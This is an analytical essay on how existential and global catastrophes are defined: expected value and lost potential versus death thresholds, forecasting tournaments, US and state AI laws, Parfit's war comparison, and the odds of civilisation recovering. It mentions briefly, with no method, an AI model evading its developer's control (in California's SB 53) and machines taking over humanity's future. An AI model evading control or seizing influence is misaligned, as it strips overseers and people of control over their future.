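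More exactly, imaging takes the probability of each world in which the event doesn't happen and moves it to worlds in which it does, divided according to how likely each of those worlds would have been to come about if the event had happened. Imaging holds the causes of the event fixed and considers only its effects. It therefore doesn't support the inference that if the resistance had found strong evidence, the regime would probably have been locked in, because that inference reasons from the evidence back to its cause.

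Newcomb's problem shows the same difference between conditioning and imaging. You can take a closed box alone, or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she expected you to take it alone. Taking one box is strong evidence that you will be rich, but your choice can't change what is already in the box. Someone who conditions on the choice will therefore take one box, while someone who uses imaging will take both. Greaves's definition relies on one of these methods, and philosophers still disagree about which is right.

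The takeover itself qualifies only if we describe it fully. If C is "a regime takes over", expected value may hardly drop for people who think such regimes usually fall. If C is "a regime takes over that nobody can ever remove", imaging puts all the probability on futures under that regime, and expected value falls to 0, even though nobody outside the inner circle would have known.

Readers raised the problem of discoveries when Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their report online. One imagined astronomers learning that a comet was almost certain to hit the Earth. Another replied that if the news itself were the catastrophe, people could keep expected value high by not looking for comets.

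Greaves thinks that counting discoveries as catastrophes would do less practical harm than this suggests, because an honest investigation can bring good news as well as bad. In the table, the resistance has a 10% chance of finding evidence that lowers expected value to 5, and a 90% chance of finding none, which raises it to about 99.4. The average is still 90, so looking doesn't make the future worse on average. It can also help, since astronomers who look for comets may find one in time to deflect it.

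### Whose probabilities?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition handles discoveries differently by using objective probabilities, which do not depend on what anybody knows. In the online discussion, they explained that they chose these so that finding out about a disaster would not count as the disaster. If a regime is in fact unbeatable, the objective chance of overthrowing it is already close to zero before the resistance learns anything. One can then compare expected value before and after an event without imaging.

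It is hard to say what these chances are. If the laws of physics are deterministic, at the most basic level the actual future has always had a probability of 1. Expected value would never change, so nothing would ever count as a catastrophe. Greaves suggests using the chances that appear in larger-scale descriptions of the world. People say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads even if physics fixes the result. In the same way, President Kennedy could put the chance of all-out war in the Cuban missile crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even".

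But biology, psychology and political science describe the world at different levels and may give different chances. Greaves sees no obvious reason to prefer one level, and finds it needlessly complicated to call an event catastrophic at one level but not at another. One of the 2015 report's authors suggested imagining an outside observer who is "well-informed but not perfectly informed". This seems a sensible working rule, although it doesn't specify how much the observer knows.

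Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, the ones a person's evidence supports, whether or not the person has worked them out. But these cause a problem when the event is already known. Suppose a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everybody has known about it since. For anyone who assesses it in 2023, the evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the probabilities, and it seems not to be a catastrophe. To avoid this, Greaves asks whether it *was* one, using the probabilities from just before it happened. She notes that philosophers of science face a similar puzzle about how a theory can gain support from facts that everyone already knew, and she expects that whatever solves that puzzle will help here too.

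### What happens and what was to be expected

A definition could avoid all of this by judging events by their actual results. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Philosophers call this an *ex post* definition, while a definition that uses expected value is *ex ante*. Greaves considers both reasonable. Under either definition, existential risk is a matter of probability, so people would have the same reason to prevent a takeover.

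Under the *ex post* definition, the takeover with a narrow escape hatch has a 99% probability of being an existential catastrophe, while under the *ex ante* definition it is one from the start.

One commenter on the 2015 report gave the eruption of the Toba supervolcano as a possible prehistoric example, saying that only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans survived it. If that is right, an observer at the time might have put the chance of extinction at 95%, and expected value would have fallen by at least as much. Measured by expected value, the eruption was an existential catastrophe and the survivors' recovery was a eucatastrophe. The eruption doesn't count as an existential catastrophe if it is judged by what actually followed, since there are now about eight billion people.

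Judging by actual results can also mean counting harmless acts as catastrophes. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road. The delay slightly changes whom various people meet and when they have children, and a century later someone who would not otherwise have been born sets up a permanent world dictatorship. The *ex post* definition counts helping that person across the road as an existential catastrophe because it led to the dictatorship.

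Greaves finds this a little strange but perhaps acceptable. Nobody could have foreseen the dictator, and refusing to help was just as likely to lead to one, so the label would give nobody a reason to stop helping pedestrians. One could avoid the result by counting only the harm contained in the event itself, as the deaths in the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami are part of the tsunami. But then a world takeover would not qualify, because most of its harm comes in the centuries afterwards. One could instead count only the results that somebody could reasonably have predicted, but that is already close to an *ex ante* definition, and Greaves thinks it may be more natural to use expected value directly.

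### When an unlikely future holds most of the value

Another reader of the 2015 report objected that a small chance of an enormously valuable future can dominate expected value. Suppose that humanity has a 1% chance of a future worth 10,000 and a 99% chance of one worth 50. Expected value is

0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 50 = 149.5.

Now an event rules out the great future and makes the future worth 50 certain. Expected value falls by two thirds, to 50, but people will still get the future that was almost certain anyway. The reader doubted that this was a catastrophe.

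The event counts as an existential catastrophe if the cut-off is 50%, but not if it is 90%. A high cut-off doesn't answer the objection, because the great future could be worth more. If it were worth 50,000, expected value would start at 549.5, and the event would remove about 91% of it.

The reply in the discussion accepted the conclusion. Humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy, but that chance accounts for much of the expected value, and Bostrom seems to have had losing chances like this in mind. People who study existential risk normally want the definition to include a future in which progress stops for good, even if billions of people go on to live good lives.

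Measuring potential by the best possible future would make the problem worse. The best case falls from 10,000 to 50, a loss of 99.5%, and it would fall just as far if the great future had only had a one in a billion chance of happening. Expected value gives such an unlikely future almost no weight, because a one in a billion chance of a future worth 10,000 adds only 0.00001.

Forethought defines how much better one future is than another by the gambles worth taking for it. If the great future is worth 200 times as much as the ordinary one, a 1 in 200 chance of the great future, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as a guaranteed ordinary future. Many people would never give up a guaranteed good future for a gamble with a 99.5% risk of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world of a hundred billion happy and free people. MacAskill and Assadi grant that, by common-sense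 intuition, no better future could justify giving up that world for a 0.1% chance of reaching the better one and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction.

Someone who shares that intuition could limit how good any future can be. If the great future is worth only 100, the expected value starts at 50.5, and losing the chance of that future reduces it by about 1%. The objection is therefore strongest against people who would take the gamble, and they have the most reason to regard the lost chance as a disaster.

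Without an upper limit on value, expected value may not exist. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) illustrates this with the "Pasadena game", in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if heads comes on the first toss, −2 on the second and 8/3 on the third, and later prizes keep alternating between gains and losses that grow without limit. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. These terms can add up to any total, depending on their order, so the game has no expected value.

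Wilkinson argues that the far future may resemble this game, because present evidence gives us almost no information about how much good or bad will follow beyond some distant date. If so, both sides of Greaves's inequality are undefined, and we can't use it to classify even extinction as a catastrophe. Wilkinson shows that a stronger version of expected value theory can still compare such prospects. Greaves's definition could use this version, since she lets people replace expected value with whatever measure of uncertain prospects they think best.

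## Definitions by the number or share of people killed

A definition based on deaths avoids most of these difficulties. It needs only a threshold and some rules about which deaths to count, not a theory of value or probabilities for the far future. Researchers have set thresholds from ten million deaths to the deaths of nearly everyone alive. Whether a disaster qualifies can depend as much on the counting rules as on the threshold.

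### The thresholds researchers use

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) count an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, even if some region of the world escaped it, but not an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage. They call the definition vague between these points and see no need yet for a precise cut-off. In both examples, one death corresponds to $1 million of damage.

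Baum (2009), in a review of Bostrom and Ćirković's book, gave its definition of a global catastrophe as at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. This turns the top of the book's vague range into a minimum. Bostrom and Ćirković don't seem to have meant the figures as the whole definition, since they also list worldwide tyranny as a possible global catastrophe, and a tyranny could do enormous harm without killing 10 million people.

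Most later definitions use a share of the population instead. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues wrote *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (2016) to show policymakers how different risks relate to one another and who should deal with them. Their definition, as quoted by Gizmodo, covers events or processes that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact". *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) uses nearly the same threshold, the death of 10% of humanity or "severe damage on a similar scale".

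These extra clauses include disasters that ruin lives without killing people, but they give up some of the precision that makes a death threshold attractive, because a "comparable impact" can't be counted. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* goes further, mentioning definitions that cover events that would "kill or seriously harm" more than 10% of people. It also doubts that a precise cut-off is possible or meaningful. Under such a definition, a famine that left a billion people badly malnourished would qualify even if nearly all of them survived.

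*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets two thresholds for research into the worst effects of climate change. A loss of at least 10% of the global population is a "global decimation", and a loss of 25% is a global catastrophe. Both definitions also require severe disruption of systems the whole world depends on, such as food, and a timeframe of "years or decades". Writers on global catastrophe had used a 25% threshold since at least 1999.

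Forecasters needed stricter wording for a 2022 contest among 169 people, described in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some were specialists in a particular danger and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In the contest, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the population within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

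| Definition | Threshold | Number of people today | Time window | Required cause | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion clearly enough; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion clearly not | 10 million | None | Any | Marking out a field of study |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | About 10% killed, or a comparable impact | 800 million | None | Any | Advice to policymakers |
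| Kemp and colleagues, decimation | At least 10% lost, with severe disruption of critical systems | 800 million | Years or decades | Any; applied to climate change | Research on worst cases |
| Kemp and colleagues, catastrophe | 25% lost, with the same disruption | 2 billion | Years or decades | Any; applied to climate change | Research on worst cases |
| Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe | More than 10% killed | 800 million | Five years | A named danger such as AI, or any cause | Forecasts that can be settled |
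| Forecasting Research Institute, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | All but 5,000 | By a set date, such as 2100 | A named danger such as AI, or any cause | Forecasts that can be settled |

The numbers in the third column are based on a world population of eight billion, so 10 million deaths is one person in 800. The 10% threshold is 800 million deaths, which is 80 times as many and more than the population of Europe.

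### How past disasters measure up

Bostrom and Ćirković think that many disasters have killed more than 10 million people. Their partial list includes the An Shi Rebellion in eighth-century China, the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza, both world wars and the famine of the Great Leap Forward. They add that the length of the list depends on how one groups events. The famines in British India are a single entry, for example, although they were separate events spread over many years.

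The Global Challenges Foundation describes a global catastrophic risk as one that affects people across several continents, so it would presumably leave out the Taiping Rebellion and the Great Leap Forward, which were disasters within China.

Few disasters have killed close to 10% of humanity. HuffPost, reporting on the 2016 study, said the 1918 influenza killed up to one person in twenty, and the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian each killed perhaps one in six. *The Extinction Tournament* estimates that the Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about 20%.

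| Disaster | Estimated share of humanity killed | Same share of today's population |
|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian | About 17% | 1.3 billion |
| Mongol conquests | About 20% | 1.6 billion |
| Black Death | 17% to 20% | 1.3 to 1.6 billion |
| 1918 influenza | 1% to 5.5% | 90 to 440 million |

All of these figures are uncertain. Nobody counted the world's population in the sixth or the fourteenth century, so historians must estimate both the number of dead and the number of people alive beforehand. Even for 1918, the range is wide. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2016 blog post, reports that estimates often run from 20 to 50 million deaths and that some reach 100 million. About 1.8 billion people were alive then, so the lowest estimate is roughly 1% of humanity and the highest is between 5% and 6%, which puts "one in twenty" near the top of the range.

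The uncertainty matters less for some thresholds than for others. On every one of these estimates, the 1918 influenza killed more than 10 million people and less than 10% of humanity. But *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* quotes another of the tournament's questions, about engineered pathogens, which had a threshold of 1%. On the lowest estimate, the influenza would only just have passed that threshold.

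Kemp and colleagues intended 10% to mark a loss that has happened before and 25% to mark one that has not. The main support for this choice is the Black Death, whose estimated toll of 17% to 20% falls between the two. If the true toll was half as large, the Black Death would not be a precedent for a 10% loss, and the choice would have to rest on the Mongol conquests or the Plague of Justinian, whose tolls are no easier to establish.

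### Which deaths count

A threshold can be a share of the population or an absolute number of deaths. One argument for using a number is that each death is equally bad, however many people are alive. A share may be preferred because a society's ability to keep going depends on how much of it survives. Ten million deaths meant one person in 180 in 1918 but would mean only one in 800 today, and hospitals, farms and governments would cope with the smaller share far more easily. However, the number of deaths needed to meet a share threshold grows with the population. A 10% threshold now requires 800 million deaths, roughly twice the number of people alive at the time of the Black Death.

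A definition based on deaths must also specify whether it counts only people who die or also people who are never born. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the tournament's question, which counts only deaths the pathogen causes among people who were alive when the five-year period began. A virus that made a tenth of humanity infertile would not count, and neither would the death of a baby born in the second year of a plague.

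Kemp and colleagues write of a "loss" of population rather than deaths, which, read literally, could include a fall in births. The world's population could shrink by a quarter over several decades because people chose to have small families, and few would call that a catastrophe. The requirement that critical systems be severely disrupted rules out most such cases. But it also rules out some terrible events, such as a disease that killed a tenth of humanity, mostly the very old, while farms and power stations kept running.

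A definition based on deaths also needs a time limit, because about 60 million people die in a normal year. Over five years that is 300 million people, almost 4% of humanity, and after about fourteen years it passes 10%. The definition therefore has to count only deaths from a particular cause, or only deaths beyond the usual number, and both become harder to establish as the period gets longer.

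A short window makes counting easier but excludes slow disasters. Suppose that a series of crop failures and wars kills 1.6 billion people, a fifth of humanity, at an even rate over 25 years. That is 320 million deaths in any five-year period, or 4% of today's population, so the disaster would not be a catastrophe under the tournament's definition. A pandemic that killed 810 million people in a single year and then ended would be one, with about half as many deaths. The definitions in *Climate Endgame* allow for decades, so they would count the slow disaster as a global decimation if it severely disrupted food or other critical systems.

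*The Extinction Tournament* notes that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet the five-year test. On its figures, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed far more than 10% of humanity, but over a few decades. Whether the Black Death qualifies depends on when its victims died. The first wave crossed most of Europe in about five years, and a historian who thought that most of the deaths worldwide fell within a similar period could conclude that it did.

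A window limits how long the deaths may take once a disaster starts. It doesn't imply that the disaster will start soon, but it is easily confused with the period a forecast covers. The definition that Gizmodo quotes from the 2016 report has no time limit, yet the article introduces the report as a list of disasters that could kill a tenth of humanity "within five years". According to the 2016 blog post, the Daily Mail's headline had killer robots, asteroids or pandemics wiping out humanity in the next five years. That headline also confused 10% of humanity with all of it.

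Another difficulty is whether to count indirect deaths. Bostrom and Ćirković observe that many kinds of disaster do much of their damage by disrupting social order, and that a large asteroid impact, a supervolcano and a nuclear war would all change the climate by throwing soot and other particles into the atmosphere. Most victims of a nuclear war might starve in countries that no bomb had hit, and a count that excluded them would greatly understate the death toll.

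Whether Covid-19 reached even the lowest threshold, ten million deaths, depends on which figure one uses. Official counts put the deaths at about seven million. The World Health Organization estimated that almost 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021, including some who died of the virus without a diagnosis and some whom hospitals could not treat for other conditions.

When a question is about deaths from a particular cause, somebody also has to decide which deaths to attribute to it. If terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen and it killed a billion people, the deaths could count towards the risk from AI, the risk from engineered pathogens or both. Climate change creates the same problem, because it can contribute to wars and epidemics that also have other causes. Kemp and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for a danger that stays dormant until conditions change.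 A warmer climate that people can live with in peacetime might kill hundreds of millions after a nuclear war, when the survivors could no longer get food where it was needed. A forecaster would have to guess how a judge would divide those deaths between the war and the climate.

None of the death thresholds in the table depends on whether humanity recovers. A plague that kills 12% of people counts the same whether the survivors' grandchildren are richer than anyone today or civilisation never returns. Kemp and colleagues warn that climate change could undermine humanity's ability to rebuild after some other disaster, but they treat this as a reason to study climate change, not as part of the threshold.

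### What counting makes possible, and what it misses

A death threshold is especially useful because people with very different values can agree on whether a disaster has met it. Two forecasters might disagree about whether future generations matter, or whether a world run by machines could be good. If they bet on whether AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, they can still agree afterwards on who won, provided they agree on what caused the deaths.

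An observer settling a bet on lost potential would need to know what humanity could otherwise have become. They might have to wait centuries to find out, or might never find out, as in Greaves's secret lock-in. The tournament's organisers probably chose to count deaths and survivors for this reason, even though the contest had "existential risk" in its name.

The tournament's other questions also needed clear answers. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the near-term questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute could score the forecasts. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available estimates of future biological catastrophes. It can use them this way because the questions specify how many people must die, and how fast, for an event to count.

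A count of deaths could in principle settle these forecasts, but no one would be alive to receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and few participants will be alive in 2100. For these distant questions, the organisers in 2022 used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for guessing what other participants will predict.

A survivor count is measurable, but it can be a poor proxy for extinction. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Forecasters in the tournament pointed out that uncontacted peoples alone may number about ten thousand, so a disaster could destroy every city, farm and government on Earth and still not qualify. The threshold can also count humanity as extinct when it is able to recover. If only a thousand breeding pairs survived the Toba eruption, the whole human population, children included, may have been below 5,000.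 The tournament's rule would then have counted humanity as extinct, even though the population later grew to eight billion.

The 10% line is arbitrary in the same way. No doctor or politician would respond differently to a plague that killed 799 million people than to one that killed 801 million. Kemp and colleagues admit that their thresholds are partly arbitrary and offer them as rules of thumb. They also want researchers to consider illness and cultural and economic losses, which a death toll leaves out. This approach is sensible for a research agenda, where it matters little if a case falls just short of a threshold, but a forecasting question needs an exact boundary.

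The potential definition is also vague, and Kemp and colleagues consider it the worse of the two. They call the usual definition of existential risk "deeply ambiguous" and say a society would have to discuss and settle its long-term values before applying it. They would welcome that discussion but don't think scientists should have to wait for it before studying how climate change might kill a quarter of humanity. In a later chapter, Kemp (2023) argues that existing definitions of "existential" aren't useful for assessing catastrophic risk, and that it makes little sense to ask whether climate change is "an existential threat".

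The case for defining existential catastrophe by deaths is persuasive for mass death, because an epidemiologist or a crop scientist can estimate how many people a failed harvest would kill without any view on what humanity should do with the next million years. It is much less persuasive for disasters whose main harm isn't death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that mortality alone cannot measure how severe an existential catastrophe is. Its endpoints include a permanent loss of people's influence over their own future, which might kill many people, a few or nobody. A researcher using only the 10% threshold would have no way to record that loss.

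### One name for two ideas

The term "global catastrophic risk" is not always defined by a death toll. According to a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, defined these as risks that could "change the very long-term trajectory of humanity in a less favorable direction". Its examples ranged from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation and human extinction.

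Open Philanthropy's definition is closer to Ord's than to a 10% threshold, but it is much easier to meet than Ord's. A lasting slowdown in living standards could count even if it killed no one and might reduce humanity's potential only slightly. The imagined plague that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe for Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, but for Open Philanthropy it would count only if it changed the long-term course of history.

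GiveWell notes that other people who work on these risks use "global catastrophic risk" for mass death short of extinction. The term may therefore cover different events in a grant announcement than in a forecasting question. One person could call global catastrophic risk from AI high because machines may gradually take over decisions from people, while another could call it low because they don't expect 800 million deaths.

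### Death counts in law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines both "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" in United States law without specifying a number of deaths. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale, and existential risk as the risk of human extinction. The Act requires the federal government to assess these risks, and RAND (2024) assigned teams for that work to artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Under the Act, a permanent world dictatorship could count as a global catastrophe because it would set civilisation back, but not as an existential one while people remained alive.

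State laws on AI set very low numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to explain how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

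New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, with the same $1 billion alternative. Amendments then aligned it with California's law, including the threshold of more than 50 people. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

The state laws' threshold of 50 people is one two-hundredth of the 10,000 deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković consider clearly too few for a global catastrophe. Their figure of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times the legal threshold, and the thresholds of 10% and 25% of the world population are 16 million and 40 million times it. The gaps are even wider because the laws also count serious injuries. The financial thresholds differ by a smaller factor of 10,000, with $1 billion in the laws and $10 trillion in the book.

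The legal thresholds are so much lower than the research ones because legislators want companies to take precautions against accidents and attacks that could plausibly happen in the next few years. If a duty applied only to risks of 800 million deaths, companies could easily dismiss it as remote. If a model helped someone kill 60 people, that would count as a catastrophe under California's law but not under any of the research definitions.

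The low threshold of 50 people doesn't make the legal definition broader in every respect. A model that evades its developer's control creates a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if it could also contribute to the deaths, injuries or property damage that the law specifies. If machines took control of humanity's future without hurting anyone or damaging property, the takeover would not meet the definition.

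## When mass death destroys the long-term future

People who count deaths and people who measure lost potential can disagree completely about a war that kills nearly everybody. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks whether the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war or between the 99% war and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he believed the second was "very much greater".

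If only the number of deaths mattered, the majority would be right. With eight billion people alive today, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would add the remaining 80 million. The step from peace to the war is therefore 99 times as large as the step from the war to extinction. On their own, 80 million deaths would be 1% of today's population, far short of the 10% threshold.

Parfit, like Ord, starts from the premise that humanity's future could be far longer than its past. He expects the Earth to remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago.

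The argument also needs a premise about value, and Parfit thought two very different groups would each supply one. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total amount of happiness, would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. The second group cares little about that total and much more about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would mourn the lost achievements, because the greatest ones would probably have come in later centuries.

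Finally, the 1% who survive the war must be able to restore humanity's long future, a premise Parfit hardly discusses. If it holds, the rest of the argument follows easily, because on Bostrom's cautious figure of 10,000 trillion future lives, extinction would mean the loss of more than a million times as many lives as the 99% war. But if the survivors can never rebuild, the 99% war has already destroyed most of what Parfit wanted to protect, and the further loss from extinction may be smaller than the loss from the war.

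### How people judge the comparison

Parfit only guessed at what most people believe. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked more than two thousand people. In the plain version of the question, the three outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked them in the expected order then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third.

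Four other versions changed the story. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, participants read a reminder to think about long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover unless everybody died. In the last, survivors would recover and then have a very long future, "better than today in every conceivable way". The table gives the percentage who judged the step to extinction greater, among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

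| Version | Britain (1,251 people) | United States (855) | Oxford students (196) | People who put existential risk first (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Excellent long future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit had therefore guessed correctly about the general public. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterility versions support the point about victims, since both make the immediate harm less vivid, although the American result for sterility just missed statistical significance. The effect of the reminder suggests that many people had not thought about later generations.

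The plain version doesn't mention recovery, so someone who cared only about the distant future would also choose the step from peace if they expected civilisation never to recover from losing 80% of its people. In the version with the excellent future, civilisation does recover. Some of the rise from 23% to 77% in Britain may therefore come from the recovery and not from the quality of the future. Even in this version, almost a quarter of the British participants thought the deaths of the first 80% made the greater difference.

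Later surveys suggest that people do think about the long term when they consider extinction on its own. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, participants most strongly endorsed three reasons why extinction would be bad. Two of them, the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, would apply even if nobody suffered. The third was the pain of those who died.

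### From deaths to lost value

To connect a death toll with the expected-value definition, we need two quantities. Let r be the chance that civilisation never recovers from an event, and let d be the proportion by which the value of the future falls if it does recover. Count a future without recovery as worth nothing. If the future had an expected value of V before the event, its expected value afterwards is (1 − r)(1 − d)V, so the share lost is

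1 − (1 − r)(1 − d) = r + (1 − r)d.

The r on the right covers futures in which civilisation never recovers, and the other term covers those in which it recovers but does less well than it otherwise would have.

Suppose that an event kills 90% of humanity, with r = 5% and d = 10%. The share lost is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145,

or 14.5%. Under every population-loss definition, an event that kills more than seven billion people at once is a catastrophe. Under the expected-value definition with a cut-off of one half, it is not an existential catastrophe, or anywhere near one. For it to qualify with the same d, r would have to exceed (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), which is about 44%. Someone would have to think that recovery was not much more likely than permanent ruin.

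The table shows how high r must be for other values of d, with a cut-off of one half and with the stricter 0.9 that Greaves suggests for α.

| Fall in value if civilisation recovers (d) | r needed to lose more than half | r needed to lose more than 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Above 50% | Above 90% |
| 10% | Above 44% | Above 89% |
| 25% | Above 33% | Above 87% |
| 50% | Anything above 0% | Above 80% |

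Parfit's comparison depends on the same calculation. If the 99% war destroys 14.5% of the future's expected value, killing the survivors destroys the other 85.5%, so the step to extinction is much larger. The two steps are equal if the war destroys exactly half. Someone who thinks the surviving 1% would probably never rebuild can therefore accept everything Parfit believed about value and still reject his conclusion.

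The number of dead matters in the formula only through its effect on r and d, which other kinds of damage also affect. A disease that killed 90% of people and left every farm and library intact might be easier to recover from than a war that killed half and ruined the soil.

Counting a future without recovery as worthless is a simplification, but it has little effect on the result. The Earth could perhaps support ten million hunter-gatherers at a time. Bostrom's cautious estimate of humanity's potential assumes a billion people at a time, so even if the hunter-gatherers lasted just as long and lived just as well, they would achieve only 1% of that potential. Including them lowers the loss in the example from 14.5% to 14.45%.

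The meaning of "recover" matters more. Survivors might get back to farming, to industry, or to a society that could eventually leave the Earth, each harder than the one before. An estimate of r based on a return to industry will be too low for someone who thinks most of the future's value lies in space.

### Would anyone survive?

Civilisation could fail to recover because the survivors die out or because they live on without rebuilding. In a study of collapse posted on the EA Forum, Luisa Rodriguez estimated the chance that the survivors would die out within about a generation. She described three disasters of increasing severity.

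| Killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None of importance | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe climate change, as in a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the initial disaster leaves between 8,000 and 80,000 people. This is partly because she puts the minimum viable population at just 100 to 1,000. She mentions that today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

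A disaster that directly killed half of humanity could end up killing about 99% if it also brought down civilisation everywhere. Rodriguez doubts that it would, but if it did, the food in shops and warehouses would last the four billion survivors only several months to a year. She expects violent competition for that food, which might reduce the survivors to between 10 and 100 million.

Survivors could live on leftover supplies for perhaps a year to a decade while they learned to feed themselves. Learning this is hard in unfamiliar country, as the men of the Franklin expedition found when they died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted successfully for millennia. But one to two billion people already know how to grow their own food as subsistence farmers, and other survivors would have knives, matches and books that prehistoric people lacked.

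One has to be very pessimistic to expect extinction, even after a disaster that kills 99.9% of humanity. Suppose the eight million survivors live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors lived in only eight groups of a million, the same 99% would make extinction 92% likely, but that assumes a million people would almost always fail to keep even a small community alive.

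The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others'. That might be true of a drought or a poisoned river, but not of a lasting disease or a worldwide famine, which could strike every group at once. Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation would then underestimate the chance of extinction, but she replies that large disasters are rarely uniform. In models of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30 °C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10 °C in the Southern, so farming might continue in Australia or New Zealand.

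Her estimates are only a first attempt. She reports spending two or three hours on whether farming could continue after a nuclear war, for example, and one or two on conflict among the survivors. Still, so few survivors are needed to repopulate that her main conclusion is hard to avoid for disasters that kill 90% of people. A high value of r for such a disaster has to come mainly from the possibility that the survivors never rebuild.

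### Would they rebuild?

The optimistic case is that survivors could rebuild with what a disaster left behind. A Happier World, a video series that summarises a chapter of Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, considers a war that kills 99% of people. The 80 million left would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have far more to work with. They could use surviving machines and take others apart to see how they worked. Some would be engineers, chemists or farmers, and libraries would hold much of what the survivors didn't know.

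Knowledge is especially useful when the materials are simple. Dehydration from diarrhoea once killed enormous numbers of people, but treating it takes only sugar, salt and clean water. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. People in the Bronze Age had clay and charcoal too, but didn't know that such a workshop was possible.

Natural disasters would also be unlikely to wipe out the survivors before they rebuilt, even if rebuilding was slow. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used how long the genus *Homo* has lasted to estimate in 2019 that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year. If rebuilding took 10,000 years, natural disasters would have at most about a 1% chance of ending humanity first. If it took 200,000 years, about as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, the chance would be at most about 21%.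 These figures exclude weapons and other human-made dangers, which could return well before civilisation was secure again.

Past recoveries from collapse are somewhat encouraging. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings, but some trains were running within days and the population recovered within a decade. Europe regained its pre-plague population about two centuries after the Black Death. After the Western Empire fell, however, the city of Rome didn't pass its ancient peak population again until the 1930s.

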